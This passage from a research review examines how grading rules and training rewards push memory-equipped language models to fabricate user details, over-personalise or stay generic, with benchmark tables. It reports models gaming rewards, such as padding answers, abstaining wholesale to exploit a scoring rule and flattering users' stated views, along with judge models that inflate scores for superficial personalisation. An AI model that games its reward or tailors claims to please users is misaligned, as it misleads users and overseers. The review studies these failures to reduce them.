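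Equal penalties still reward better recall. With both set at 3, a model that raises its chance of being right about the user's view of jazz from 60% to 95% raises its average score from −0.6 to 0.8. Such a test can rank models by how well they remember users, and it gives developers who train on it a reason to improve memory. But it gives a model no incentive to stay generic when its memory fails.

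Only the gaps between the three scores matter, so the formula also works for scales without penalties. The threshold is the gap between the generic and fabricated scores, divided by the gap between the correct and fabricated scores. *The Severance Problem* gives a generic reply 2 out of 5. A tailored reply that will score either 5 or 1 has a higher expected score than the generic one when its chance of scoring 5 is above (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%, which is a low threshold for claims about someone's health or finances.

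The formula assumes that a generic answer always fails, but whether it does depends on the questions. If a generic answer sometimes passes by luck and both kinds of failure score zero, a specific answer raises the expected score only when it is more likely to pass than the generic one. On PrefEval, generic answers pass at most about 8% of the time when the preference is far back in the history, so even a guess with a 10% chance of suiting the user would raise the expected score. On BEAM's preference questions, where a model without memory passed about 80%, the same guess would lower it.

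The meaning of *p* also depends on what the grader counts as correct. If the grader accepts a lucky guess, *p* is the chance that the claim is true. If the grader checks each claim against the user's history, *p* is the chance that the history supports it, and a guess about something the user never mentioned can't succeed. However, a model that has seen only a few retrieved notes can seldom be sure that the user never mentioned something. If a wrong guess and a generic answer carry equal penalties, even a slight chance that the full history supports the guess makes guessing the better choice.

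A generic answer can also do more harm than a wrong guess, in which case *g* should be larger than *f*. Suppose a note suggests, but doesn't establish, that a user asking for restaurants in Thailand has a peanut allergy. If the model wrongly assumed an allergy, the user would miss a few good meals, but a standard list of restaurants could put an allergic user in hospital. The formula then gives a threshold below zero, so the model should act on even weak evidence and, ideally, also ask the user about the allergy.

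### How longer answers collect false details

So far each answer has been right or wrong as a whole, but a personalised answer usually contains several details about the user. Suppose a grader gives a point for each correct detail and ignores false ones. Any detail that might be right then raises the average score, so the best strategy is to keep adding details.

Suppose a model mentions five details about a user, each 80% likely to be right. At one point per correct detail, it earns four points on average. If the details are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about two-thirds of such answers contain at least one fabrication. But the errors may be linked. For example, a memory system that confuses two users could get all five details wrong. Fully correct answers would then be more common than 33%, but the answers with errors would contain many more of them.

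A penalty for each false detail may not prevent fabrication. With a penalty of 3, each detail earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, because 80% is above the threshold of 75%. Including all five details therefore gives the highest expected score, even though about two-thirds of such answers will contain a fabrication. If the grader instead applies the penalty to the answer as a whole, an answer with one detail has an 80% chance of being correct and clears the threshold, but adding a second detail lowers that chance to 64%, which is below it.

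Grading by the share of details that are correct has the opposite weakness, because a generic answer with one safe detail can score perfectly, as it can on MirageBench.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models shift towards detailed fabrications when a training reward favours long, confident answers over accurate ones, and that judge models make this worse. For example, in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues showed a judge model an answer with a factual error and then the same answer with the error corrected. The correction raised the score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10, which is close to having no penalty for false details.

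### What happens when models train on these rules

The calculations show which behaviour scores best, but a model might not learn it. Chen and colleagues tested whether a model does by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on different rewards. Their experiments concern facts about the world, not about a user.

Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward) scores each answer as a whole. During training, the model writes several answers to each question. A program retrieves relevant web documents, and a larger model checks each answer against them. An answer scores 0 if the larger model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also scores 1.

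This reward should make a model abstain on everything, according to the threshold formula. An abstention scores as much as a correct answer, so the threshold is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, and a specific answer never scores higher than an abstention. The model keeps answering because a second term in the training objective deducts points as its behaviour moves away from the original model's. The easiest way to gain reward without changing much is to keep the answers that were already right and replace doubtful ones with "I don't know".

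In one experiment, the researchers gave the second term too little weight, and the model avoided errors by writing answers too short to be useful. Tripling the term's weight prevented this.

On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%. Correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%, so a test that counted only correct answers would have scored the trained model slightly lower. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was almost the same before and after training (20.2% and 20.6%), so the model hadn't forgotten what it knew.

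The trained model was still far too confident. It got 60% of its attempted answers wrong, and with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it would have scored lower than a model that always abstained.

The researchers also trained the same model on two other rewards, an overall quality score from a judge model and VeriScore, which was based on the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents supported. The table gives the percentage of claims in long answers that were wrong, the percentage of short questions answered wrongly, and the score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model rates general helpfulness.

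| Training reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Judge's quality score | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

These results match the two weaknesses described above. Training on the judge's score made long answers less accurate. Training on the share of supported claims made them more accurate but less helpful and more generic. Chen and colleagues found that the model padded its answers with irrelevant facts or fell back on bland, trivially true statements.

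Binary RAR mostly avoided both problems. In biographies of real people, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model left out were wrong.

Applying Binary RAR unchanged to personalised answers would be risky, because it checks for contradictions and not for support. Web documents will often contradict a wrong date of birth, but a user's history is unlikely to contradict an invented love of ghost stories, because the user probably never mentioned the subject. The invented preference and a generic answer would both earn full marks.

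### Rewards for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) directly varied the score for abstaining. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. With an abstention score of *r*, the formula gives a threshold of (1 + *r*)/2. The table lists these thresholds with the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

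| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Both models abstained more as the score for abstaining rose. The lowest setting puts the threshold at 25%, the chance of picking the right answer at random from four options. Abstaining at that setting could therefore never be better than guessing, and neither model abstained.

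At the highest setting, Granite stopped answering altogether. It had less knowledge than Qwen, and answering every question would have earned it slightly less than zero on average, while abstaining always earned 0.3. Some of the answers it gave up were still worth keeping, because at the setting of 0 it was right on 71% of the questions it attempted. A personalisation test that gives too much credit for generic answers could have the same effect on a model with a poor memory.

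The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little. Training also didn't always improve decisions. At the setting of 0, Qwen averaged about 0.29 after training, while the original model with the "I don't know" option would have scored 0.38.

The same approach failed on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite had abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and after training it didn't abstain at all. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". With a suitable reward, wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26% and correct ones from 46% to 35%. If a personalised model never asks the user a question, rewarding good questions may likewise have no effect until the model has been trained on some examples.

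### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The open-rubric proposal depends on models changing their behaviour when the penalty stated in the prompt changes. The evidence that they do is mixed. Kalai and colleagues found that the four models they tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

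*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a more complete failure. On three sets of questions, from school mathematics to expert-level problems, models kept answering almost everything even when the penalty for wrong answers was so high that they should have abstained on most.

Models may have more trouble deciding whether to guess than judging their own confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that scores on an earlier test improved when the researchers, rather than the models, applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. In another test, models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps. A developer could similarly have a model rate its confidence in each claim about a user, then have a program delete the claims below the threshold.

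The wording of the rule can matter too, even though a penalty for errors and a matching reward for abstaining are equivalent in theory. The I-CALM study, also covered in that review, found that models responded far more to the reward. In a small check, however, Kalai and colleagues saw similar results with both versions.

Training can make models more cautious without teaching them to follow the stated threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model on the prompt from the preprint, with a new threshold drawn at random for each question. Hallucinations fell during training, but the finished model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a different training method, RLEC, to solve this problem.

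These failures weaken the open-rubric proposal more than they weaken the basic argument about incentives. A developer who chooses between two finished models by accuracy will favour the one that guesses more, even if neither can follow a stated scoring rule.

### Are incentives the real cause?

Kalai and colleagues claim that tests help hallucinations survive later training, not that tests are their original source. OpenAI also concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues show that errors arise in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, even if the training data contain none. In a simplified setting, the error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the data. An ordinary user's tastes probably won't appear in the training data at all, so a model without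 access to the user's history can only guess at them from what similar people like.

Some errors don't come from guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model can be confident and wrong, for instance when it repeats a common misconception. A penalty won't deter a model from answering if its confidence is above the threshold. With personal memory, the most likely cause of such errors is an outdated note, which has to be prevented by better updating rather than a different scoring rule.

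Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, locate the problem in how models use the information they have to choose between answering and abstaining. They tested ten models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each reply began, they measured how strongly the model favoured words that start an answer over words that start an abstention. This measure usually distinguished the two kinds of question, so the models had some information about which ones they couldn't answer. Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions, they still favoured answering. Components in earlier layers built up a tendency to answer, and later components pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse it.

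Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small program to use the activity of these components to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own. So developers may be able to reduce unsupported answers without changing any test.

This account is compatible with the incentive account, since training that rewards guessing could be why the tendency to answer is so strong. Nguyen and colleagues mention that training and evaluation tend to reward guessing. A developer who adopted their program would still need a test that penalises wrong answers to see its full benefit, because binary grading scores every extra abstention the same as an error.

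Choosing the penalty is harder. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that how much harm an error does depends on the situation, and that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Stating one in a test makes the scoring clear, but it doesn't show whether a model can judge without being told that an allergy calls for more care than a taste in music. Their scheme also classifies answers only as correct, wrong or abstaining, although the preprint lists hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to express uncertainty. If a personalised model is unsure whether a user likes jazz, it could suggest one jazz club and one alternative, but it's not obvious how a three-way rule would score that answer.

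## Tests in which the generic answer is the right one

An over-personalised answer passes a hallucination check because its details are all true, as are the user's job and cat in the New Orleans example. A penalty on generic answers can make this fault more common. If the same user asks which time zone New Orleans is in, "Central Time" is the right answer for anyone. A test that penalises every generic answer would score "Central Time, which is worth knowing if you do any accounting while you're there" higher.

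*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a prompt with the opposite rule, which tells the model to prefer "a clean, generic answer" to one that forces in unrelated personal details. Several benchmarks now test this restraint, but only some also check that the model uses its memory when it should.

### Irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy

OP-Bench contains 1,700 items, which Hu and colleagues built from the long conversations of 20 people in the LoCoMo dataset.

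Besides the 418 irrelevant items, 882 test repetition by asking varied questions about subjects the user cares about. A model does badly if its replies keep returning to the same memories. Mentioning a hobby once may be fine, so this fault can only be detected across several replies. The researchers convert each reply into numbers that represent its meaning, calculate the average similarity *s* between pairs of replies, and give a score of 1 − *s*. Jiang and colleagues include a similar task in PersonaMem-v3, which checks whether a system stops bringing up a preference after using it several times.

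The remaining 400 items test sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or balance. Some contain a false fact or an extreme moral claim that the user might like to hear. Half of them refer to something the user never said, such as "Do you remember when I told you I studied abroad in Germany?" A model that claims to remember is fabricating, so a hallucination check should catch this failure.

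The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100, with higher scores for more restraint.

| Memory method | Irrelevant, unrelated topic | Irrelevant, related topic | Repetition | False facts | Moral claims | False memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 68.5 |
| Plain retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 26.8 |
| LDAgent | 41.6 | 41.4 | 53.7 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 21.9 |
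| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 22.2 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 47.6 | 22.3 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 23.4 |

Hu and colleagues report that every memory method lowered every score. They put the fall in overall scores at 26 to 61% across six models, although they don't seem to have calculated all the overall scores in the same way. On irrelevant questions, plain retrieval of past messages lowered scores much less than the more elaborate systems did. When a user asked what to do in a boring meeting, GPT-4o-mini with MemU suggested planning the user's next gaming marathon.

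Part of the cause is that memory systems return something even when nothing in the history fits the question. Stricter matching wouldn't solve this, because on the related-topic items the retrieved notes resembled the question. The model then relied heavily on whatever it received. In an analysis that adjusted for length, Qwen3-8B gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question.

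These scores probably exaggerate how often memory spoils an ordinary answer. The prompt told the model to act as the user's friend and, where relevant, to make its reply "personalized and engaging". Annotators also compared replies with and without memory, and kept a question only if memory had made the reply worse. This filter kept 1,700 of the 4,289 questions they reviewed and made the model without memory almost certain to do better.

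Some of the labels are also debatable. One question labelled irrelevant is "What's a fun way to spend a free afternoon?", from a user who loves taking their dogs to playdates. GPT-4o-mini suggested the dog park and scored 0.2 out of 1. Many dog owners would welcome that suggestion, and in a test like PrefEval the same question would probably be a chance for the model to use what it knows about the user.

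### Why the fixes also removed useful facts

Hu and colleagues tried five ways to reduce over-personalisation without changing the memory system. They also tested the model on LoCoMo's questions about past conversations to see whether it could still use its memory. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini with MemOS.

| Fix | OP-Bench | LoCoMo, all questions | LoCoMo, questions about time |
|---|---|---|---|
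| None | 42.0 | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| Delete irrelevant notes | 52.6 | 74.2 | 67.3 |
| Delete irrelevant notes, with worked examples | 56.6 | 69.4 | 52.3 |
| Extract relevant notes | 54.5 | 75.1 | 74.5 |
| Summarise notes as key findings | 44.7 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| Criticise and rewrite the first answer | 44.3 | 84.1 | 74.8 |

The three fixes that filtered the notes reduced over-personalisation most, but they also lowered recall. A filter selects the relevant notes before the model answers, and the model can't recover a note that the filter wrongly deletes. Recall fell most on questions about time, possibly because answering them requires a date or a second message that looks unrelated on its own.

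With worked examples, filtering raised the score on unrelated topics from 44.6 to 79.8, but the score on false memories only from 23.4 to 26.3. This makes sense, because a user who never studied in Germany has no note about it for the filter to delete, so the model has to detect that the evidence is missing.

The trade-off is avoidable. With plain retrieval, having the model criticise and rewrite its answer raised both scores, from 56.0 to 62.7 on OP-Bench and from 48.7 to 59.3 on LoCoMo. This method keeps all the notes, so the model can still use one that seemed unimportant at first. However, LoCoMo tests factual recall, so these results don't show whether the model's personalised advice also improved.

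### Avoiding harm and using memory well

*PersistBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, includes a control set to catch models that seem safe only because they ignore their memory. Each of its 500 items gives the model 4 to 16 stored memories and then a question.

Two hundred items test for leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another part without improving it. Another 200 test whether the user's stored beliefs or self-image bias an answer that should be neutral. The 100 control items call for a memory. Adapting an answer isn't sycophantic in itself. *Memadapter* (2026), which tests a method for reducing memory-driven sycophancy, accepts changes of style, tone or format, but not changing factual or moral claims to suit the user's biases.

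The researchers tested 18 models, mostly from 2025. The table shows the percentage of items that selected models failed.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Helpful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 82.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.0 | 96.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
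| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

GPT-4o would rank above Claude Opus 4.5 on leakage score alone, but it missed at least part of a helpful memory in over half of the control items, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5 (last column).

The failure rates for leakage and sycophancy are high partly because of the scoring. Each model answered each of these questions three times and failed the question if any reply was bad. A model that failed 53% of the leakage items could have leaked in as few as 18% of its replies. On the control set, each model had only one attempt per question. The researchers also searched for memories and questions that would make models fail, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. But memories do seem to cause the leakage, because swapping them between items cut the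 failure rate by a factor of 2 to 12.

Models that leaked more also tended to be more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.76. Failing to use helpful memories correlated negatively with both leakage (−0.38) and sycophancy (−0.25), so models with better recall misused their memories slightly more. With only 18 models, neither negative correlation is clearly different from zero.

The correlation with leakage also depends on two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which leaked little and often missed helpful memories. Without them, the correlation shrinks to about −0.1. There is therefore little evidence that a model has to leak to use its memory well, and Claude Opus 4.5 is a fairly good counterexample.

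Filtering memories by a similarity cutoff creates a trade-off. When the researchers passed on only memories at least 60% similar to the question, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures on the control set rose from 20% to 97%, so the system had in effect lost its memory. Using another language model to choose the memories cut leakage less, from 50% to 31%, but raised control failures only from 19% to 27%. It barely changed sycophancy.

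### Advice that leaves out useful options

A personal detail can also affect an answer without appearing in it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of effect in 13 models. Its framework, PRISK, compares answers given with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved conversations, and with both. The profile covers ten attributes, including age, profession and mental health.

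The test for irrelevant personalisation uses questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it avoids needless references to the user's profile, and the researchers convert the score to a percentage.

To measure lost options, they combined 100 requests for advice with 50 fictional people. They pooled the suggestions that models made for each request, which gave about 20 options, and marked the ones that would be useful to each person. If *A* is the set of useful options and *C* is the set the model recommends, the score is

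|*C* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|,

the share of useful options that the model includes. The table compares answers written without information about the user and answers written with both the profile and retrieval. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Free of irrelevant references: without → with | Useful options included: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 → 96.5 | 86.5 → 39.1 |
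| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86.0 | 87.4 → 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 → 61.5 | 77.8 → 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 → 49.6 | 80.0 → 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 33.8 | 86.2 → 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 → 21.5 | 71.3 → 22.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 → 15.6 | 83.0 → 30.6 |
| Average of all 13 | 100 → 54.1 | 81.3 → 39.6 |

Scores fell by an average of 45.9 points for irrelevant personalisation and 41.7 points for useful options. A similar score for resisting sycophancy fell by 61.7 points. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, reversing the preference in the user's profile made 94.8% of answers switch sides.

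GPT-5.4-mini rarely mentioned irrelevant details, but it left out more than half of the useful options. A grader looking for forced personal references would miss these omissions. Asking models to consider first whether they needed the user's information had a similarly uneven effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but the share of useful options it included rose only from 30.6 to 38.9.

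The measure of useful options doesn't penalise useless suggestions, so a model could get full marks by listing every option it can generate, while a short, well-chosen list would score badly. Some of the 41.7-point fall may therefore reflect sensible selection. It is more worrying that the omissions varied with attributes such as gender and age, even though the omitted options would have been useful to the people concerned.

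Wang and colleagues blame the profile for most of the irrelevant references. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0 with only the profile and 99.6 with only retrieval. But a separate step first decided whether each question needed retrieval. It may have skipped retrieval for many of these questions, so the result doesn't show that retrieved memories are harmless.

### When a reminder doesn't help

The large gains from PrefEval's reminder came on questions where the user's preference always mattered, and a reminder did much less well in a test where the preference sometimes didn't matter. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. Its benchmark, RPEval, labels each preference according to whether the model should ignore it, take it into account or let it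 determine the answer.

RPEval's reminder is almost the opposite of PrefEval's, although it has the same name. It tells the model to refer to the user's preferences where appropriate and that it can ignore any that don't fit. With this reminder, the share of preferences that the model handled correctly fell from 54.8% to 24.1% on failures collected from a commercial assistant, but barely changed on RPEval itself, from 40.0% to 39.5%.

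The paper doesn't explain the large fall. Any mention of preferences might make a model more likely to use them, even if the sentence says it can ignore them. The next table shows the percentage of correct written replies when the model had a single preference to consider. The reminder changed most of these scores only slightly, so they give little support for this explanation.

| Model | Should ignore: no reminder / reminder / RP-Reasoner | Should determine answer: no reminder / reminder / RP-Reasoner |
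|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 / 38 / 78 | 60 / 66 / 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 / 4 / 72 | 96 / 98 / 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 / 2 / 70 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| GPT-5 | 7 / 8 / 72 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Without help, the three larger models applied the preference almost every time, whether or not it was appropriate. They would have scored almost perfectly on a test containing only the cases in the right-hand column, where it was appropriate.

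RP-Reasoner, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, has the model work out what the user probably wants before it answers. Given a question *q* and a memory *m*, the probability of an intention *i* is

*P*(*i*|*q*, *m*) ∝ *P*(*q*|*i*, *m*) × *P*(*i*|*m*).

The first factor on the right is the probability that the user would phrase the question this way if they had that intention. The second is how plausible the intention is for this user. A language model can't calculate either probability directly, so it ranks the possible intentions on each factor, and the method picks the one with the best combined rank. In the sleep example, a user who wanted their usual music would probably have asked for a favourite track, so the wording counts against using the preference.

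The method made the models much better at ignoring irrelevant preferences, with almost no loss where a preference mattered. It handled 83.4% of preferences correctly on the commercial failures. It was less successful when the model had to weigh several preferences at once, getting only 52.2% of them right on RPEval.

As with other tests of personalisation, choosing the right behaviour was easier than producing it. With the reminder, DeepSeek-V3 correctly chose "ignore" on 38% of the relevant multiple-choice questions, but it ignored the preference in only 4% of its written replies. *PairPref* (2026) reports the same pattern on 1,227 pairs of situations in which a preference should affect only one of the two answers. Models often selected the right reply for each situation but applied the preference in both when they wrote their own.

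Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the evidence is mixed. In PRISK, larger Qwen and Llama models made fewer irrelevant references than smaller ones, and *PersistBench* found no consistent effect of size.

### Showing the direction of the error

An overall accuracy score doesn't tell a developer whether a model personalises too much or too little. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *MMPB*, address this with a single signed number. They tested 23 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The model first learns about a particular person, pet or object, and then answers questions about new pictures. Kim and colleagues calculate

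bias = accuracy when the subject is absent − accuracy when it is present.

Scores range from −100, for a model that always claims to recognise the user's dog, to +100, for one that never does, so a negative score indicates over-personalisation and a positive score under-personalisation. The models leaned towards under-personalisation in 72 of 92 cases. The cases covered two ways of introducing the subject, with and without ten turns of unrelated conversation.

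The same subtraction works for *PersistBench* if we treat leakage as personalising too much and unused helpful memories as personalising too little. GPT-4o then scores +40, GPT-5.2 +19, Claude Opus 4.5 −16 and Gemini 3 Pro −55.5. These scores somewhat overstate how prone models are to over-personalise, because leakage is based on the worst of three replies.

Llama 4 Maverick scores zero, even though it failed 59% of the items on each side. The signed score gives the direction of the error but not its size, so it is useful only alongside the two failure rates.

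The bias measure can also hide evasive replies. GPT-4o, both Claude models that Kim and colleagues tested, and one open model, InternVL2.5-78B, sometimes answered with phrases like "Unknown" or declined to identify the person. The Gemini models did not. Most of these replies answered questions about people, and in the worst case a model evaded 2,237 of 7,501 such questions. The likely cause is safety training that discourages models from identifying people in photographs. An evasive reply is wrong whether or not the person is in the picture, so it lowers both accuracies and may leave the bias unchanged.

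### What a test made only of irrelevant items would reward

On a test that contains only irrelevant items, the best strategy is to ignore everything known about the user. OP-Bench comes close to being such a test, and Hu and colleagues treat the model without memory as the upper limit that memory systems should aim for. That is reasonable for measuring restraint, but a developer who chose a system by that score alone would choose the one that remembers nothing.

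Such a test may not require a useful answer. A refusal, for example, could score 100 on PRISK's scale for irrelevant personalisation, because it contains no needless reference to the profile. Wang and colleagues partly guard against this by also measuring accuracy on established tests of knowledge and reasoning. Adding a profile lowered scores on those tests by up to 4.3 points.

The mix of questions can matter as much as the penalties. Suppose a share *w* of the items are irrelevant, the rest are settled, and each correct answer earns one point. A model that always answers generically earns about *w* of the available points, and one that always personalises, and does so correctly on the settled items, earns 1 − *w*. On a 100-item test with 90 irrelevant items, the generic model scores 80 points more than the other, and with 10 it scores 80 fewer. With 50 of each, both score 50, and a model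 can do better only by telling the two kinds of question apart.

Training only on items where the user's memories are irrelevant would be riskier than testing on them, because the training data would include no case in which leaving out a memory did harm. A model that learned not to mention the user's cat when answering a question about time zones might also fail to mention the user's peanut allergy when recommending restaurants in Thailand.

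## Whether people prefer personalised answers to generic ones

A penalty on generic answers assumes that personalised ones serve users better. That is clearly true for someone with a peanut allergy who asks about restaurants, but most questions have less at stake. Researchers have seldom checked the assumption with users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 personalisation papers from a leading 2025 conference and found only two that had tested a system on the people it was personalising for. Recent studies that asked people found no consistent preference for personalised answers.

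### What models learn from real conversations

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, divide personalisation into three steps. A model extracts details about the user from past conversations, selects those relevant to a new question, and uses them in its answer. They took 550 conversations by 50 real users from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and recruited three annotators to judge each step.

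For the first step, the annotators made 5,949 judgments about details that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from real and synthetic conversations. They found fault with an additional 22% of the details when the conversations were real. Over half of the faulty details were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". In another 16%, the model mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user. For example, one user asked for a fictional cover letter, and the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. If a memory system stores such a detail, a grader who checks answers only against the stored notes will find support for a false claim.

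The second step involved 11,919 judgments about whether a detail should affect the answer to a new question. Annotators marked about 20% of the details as relevant, while the five models tested marked 40 to 60%. The Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, a blog post about the study, gives the example of a computer-themed holiday recommendation for someone who once mentioned being a software developer.

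The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, average agreement was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators, and 0.30 between models and annotators. Taking a vote among several judge models would therefore not remove the bias.

Part of this gap may come from the instructions, which said to answer yes if a detail would change the response "in ANY way". Models may have applied this more literally than people did. But the annotators' screen showed the models' votes, which probably led people to agree with the models more often.

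### Which answers the annotators preferred

In the third step, the models wrote answers using only details that most annotators had considered relevant. This should favour personalisation, because the models didn't have to choose the details themselves. The annotators then compared each answer with a generic one, in random order, and rated each detail from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one), with 3 as neutral.

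In 54.6% of cases, the annotators judged the personalised answer no better than the generic one. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean that most people preferred generic answers. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation.

The 1,101 ratings cover only 80 pairs of answers, or about 16 per model if each model had the same number. This small sample leaves uncertainty about the finding that personalising slightly improved answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but worsened those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

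The same five models also acted as judges. All of them rated the personalised answers more highly than people did:

| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

The correlations are low partly because the annotators disagreed among themselves, with a correlation of only 0.33 between their ratings. The inflated averages are stronger evidence against the judges. Llama's ratings were the most inflated but also had the highest correlation with people's, so a judge can rate answers far too highly and still rank them about as well as other judges do.

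### Mentioning an interest without using it

Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the inflation to answers that name a detail about the user without adapting to it. Suppose a user who is interested in machine learning asks how to start learning statistics:

| Use of the interest | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Named but not used | Given your interest in machine learning, here's how to start with statistics. Read an introductory textbook, take notes and do the exercises. |
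| Used but not named | Start with probability and regression, then practise by predicting house prices from a public dataset. |

Without its opening phrase, the first answer would suit anyone. The second covers topics and includes an exercise that will help with machine learning. A judge that looks for visible signs of personalisation could still prefer the first.

To look for this bias, the researchers compared each judge's ratings of answers that mentioned a detail with its ratings of answers that didn't. Several open-weight judges rated answers with a mention higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. People's ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.03 points, so people seemed indifferent to mentions, and a rule that penalised every mention would also depart from human preferences. However, some of the answers with a mention made good use of the detail, so the comparison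 doesn't show how people felt about empty mentions.

Models that mentioned details more often in their own answers also rewarded such mentions more when judging answers. The rank correlation was 0.90, though across only five models. A developer who uses one model both to write and to grade answers may therefore fail to notice this habit.

In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that a judge can reward the appearance of personalisation even when the model knows nothing about the user. When they told Qwen3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user, its personalisation score rose from 0.81 to 1.78. Both scores are very low, and the first is below the minimum of the 1–10 scale that the paper describes, but the increase can't have come from better knowledge of the user.

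### When users judge answers to their own questions

The annotators in the WildChat study were guessing what somebody else would want, but in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on memories the person had supplied, and the other didn't. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories. The table gives the percentage of judgments in each category.

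| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without memory | About the same |
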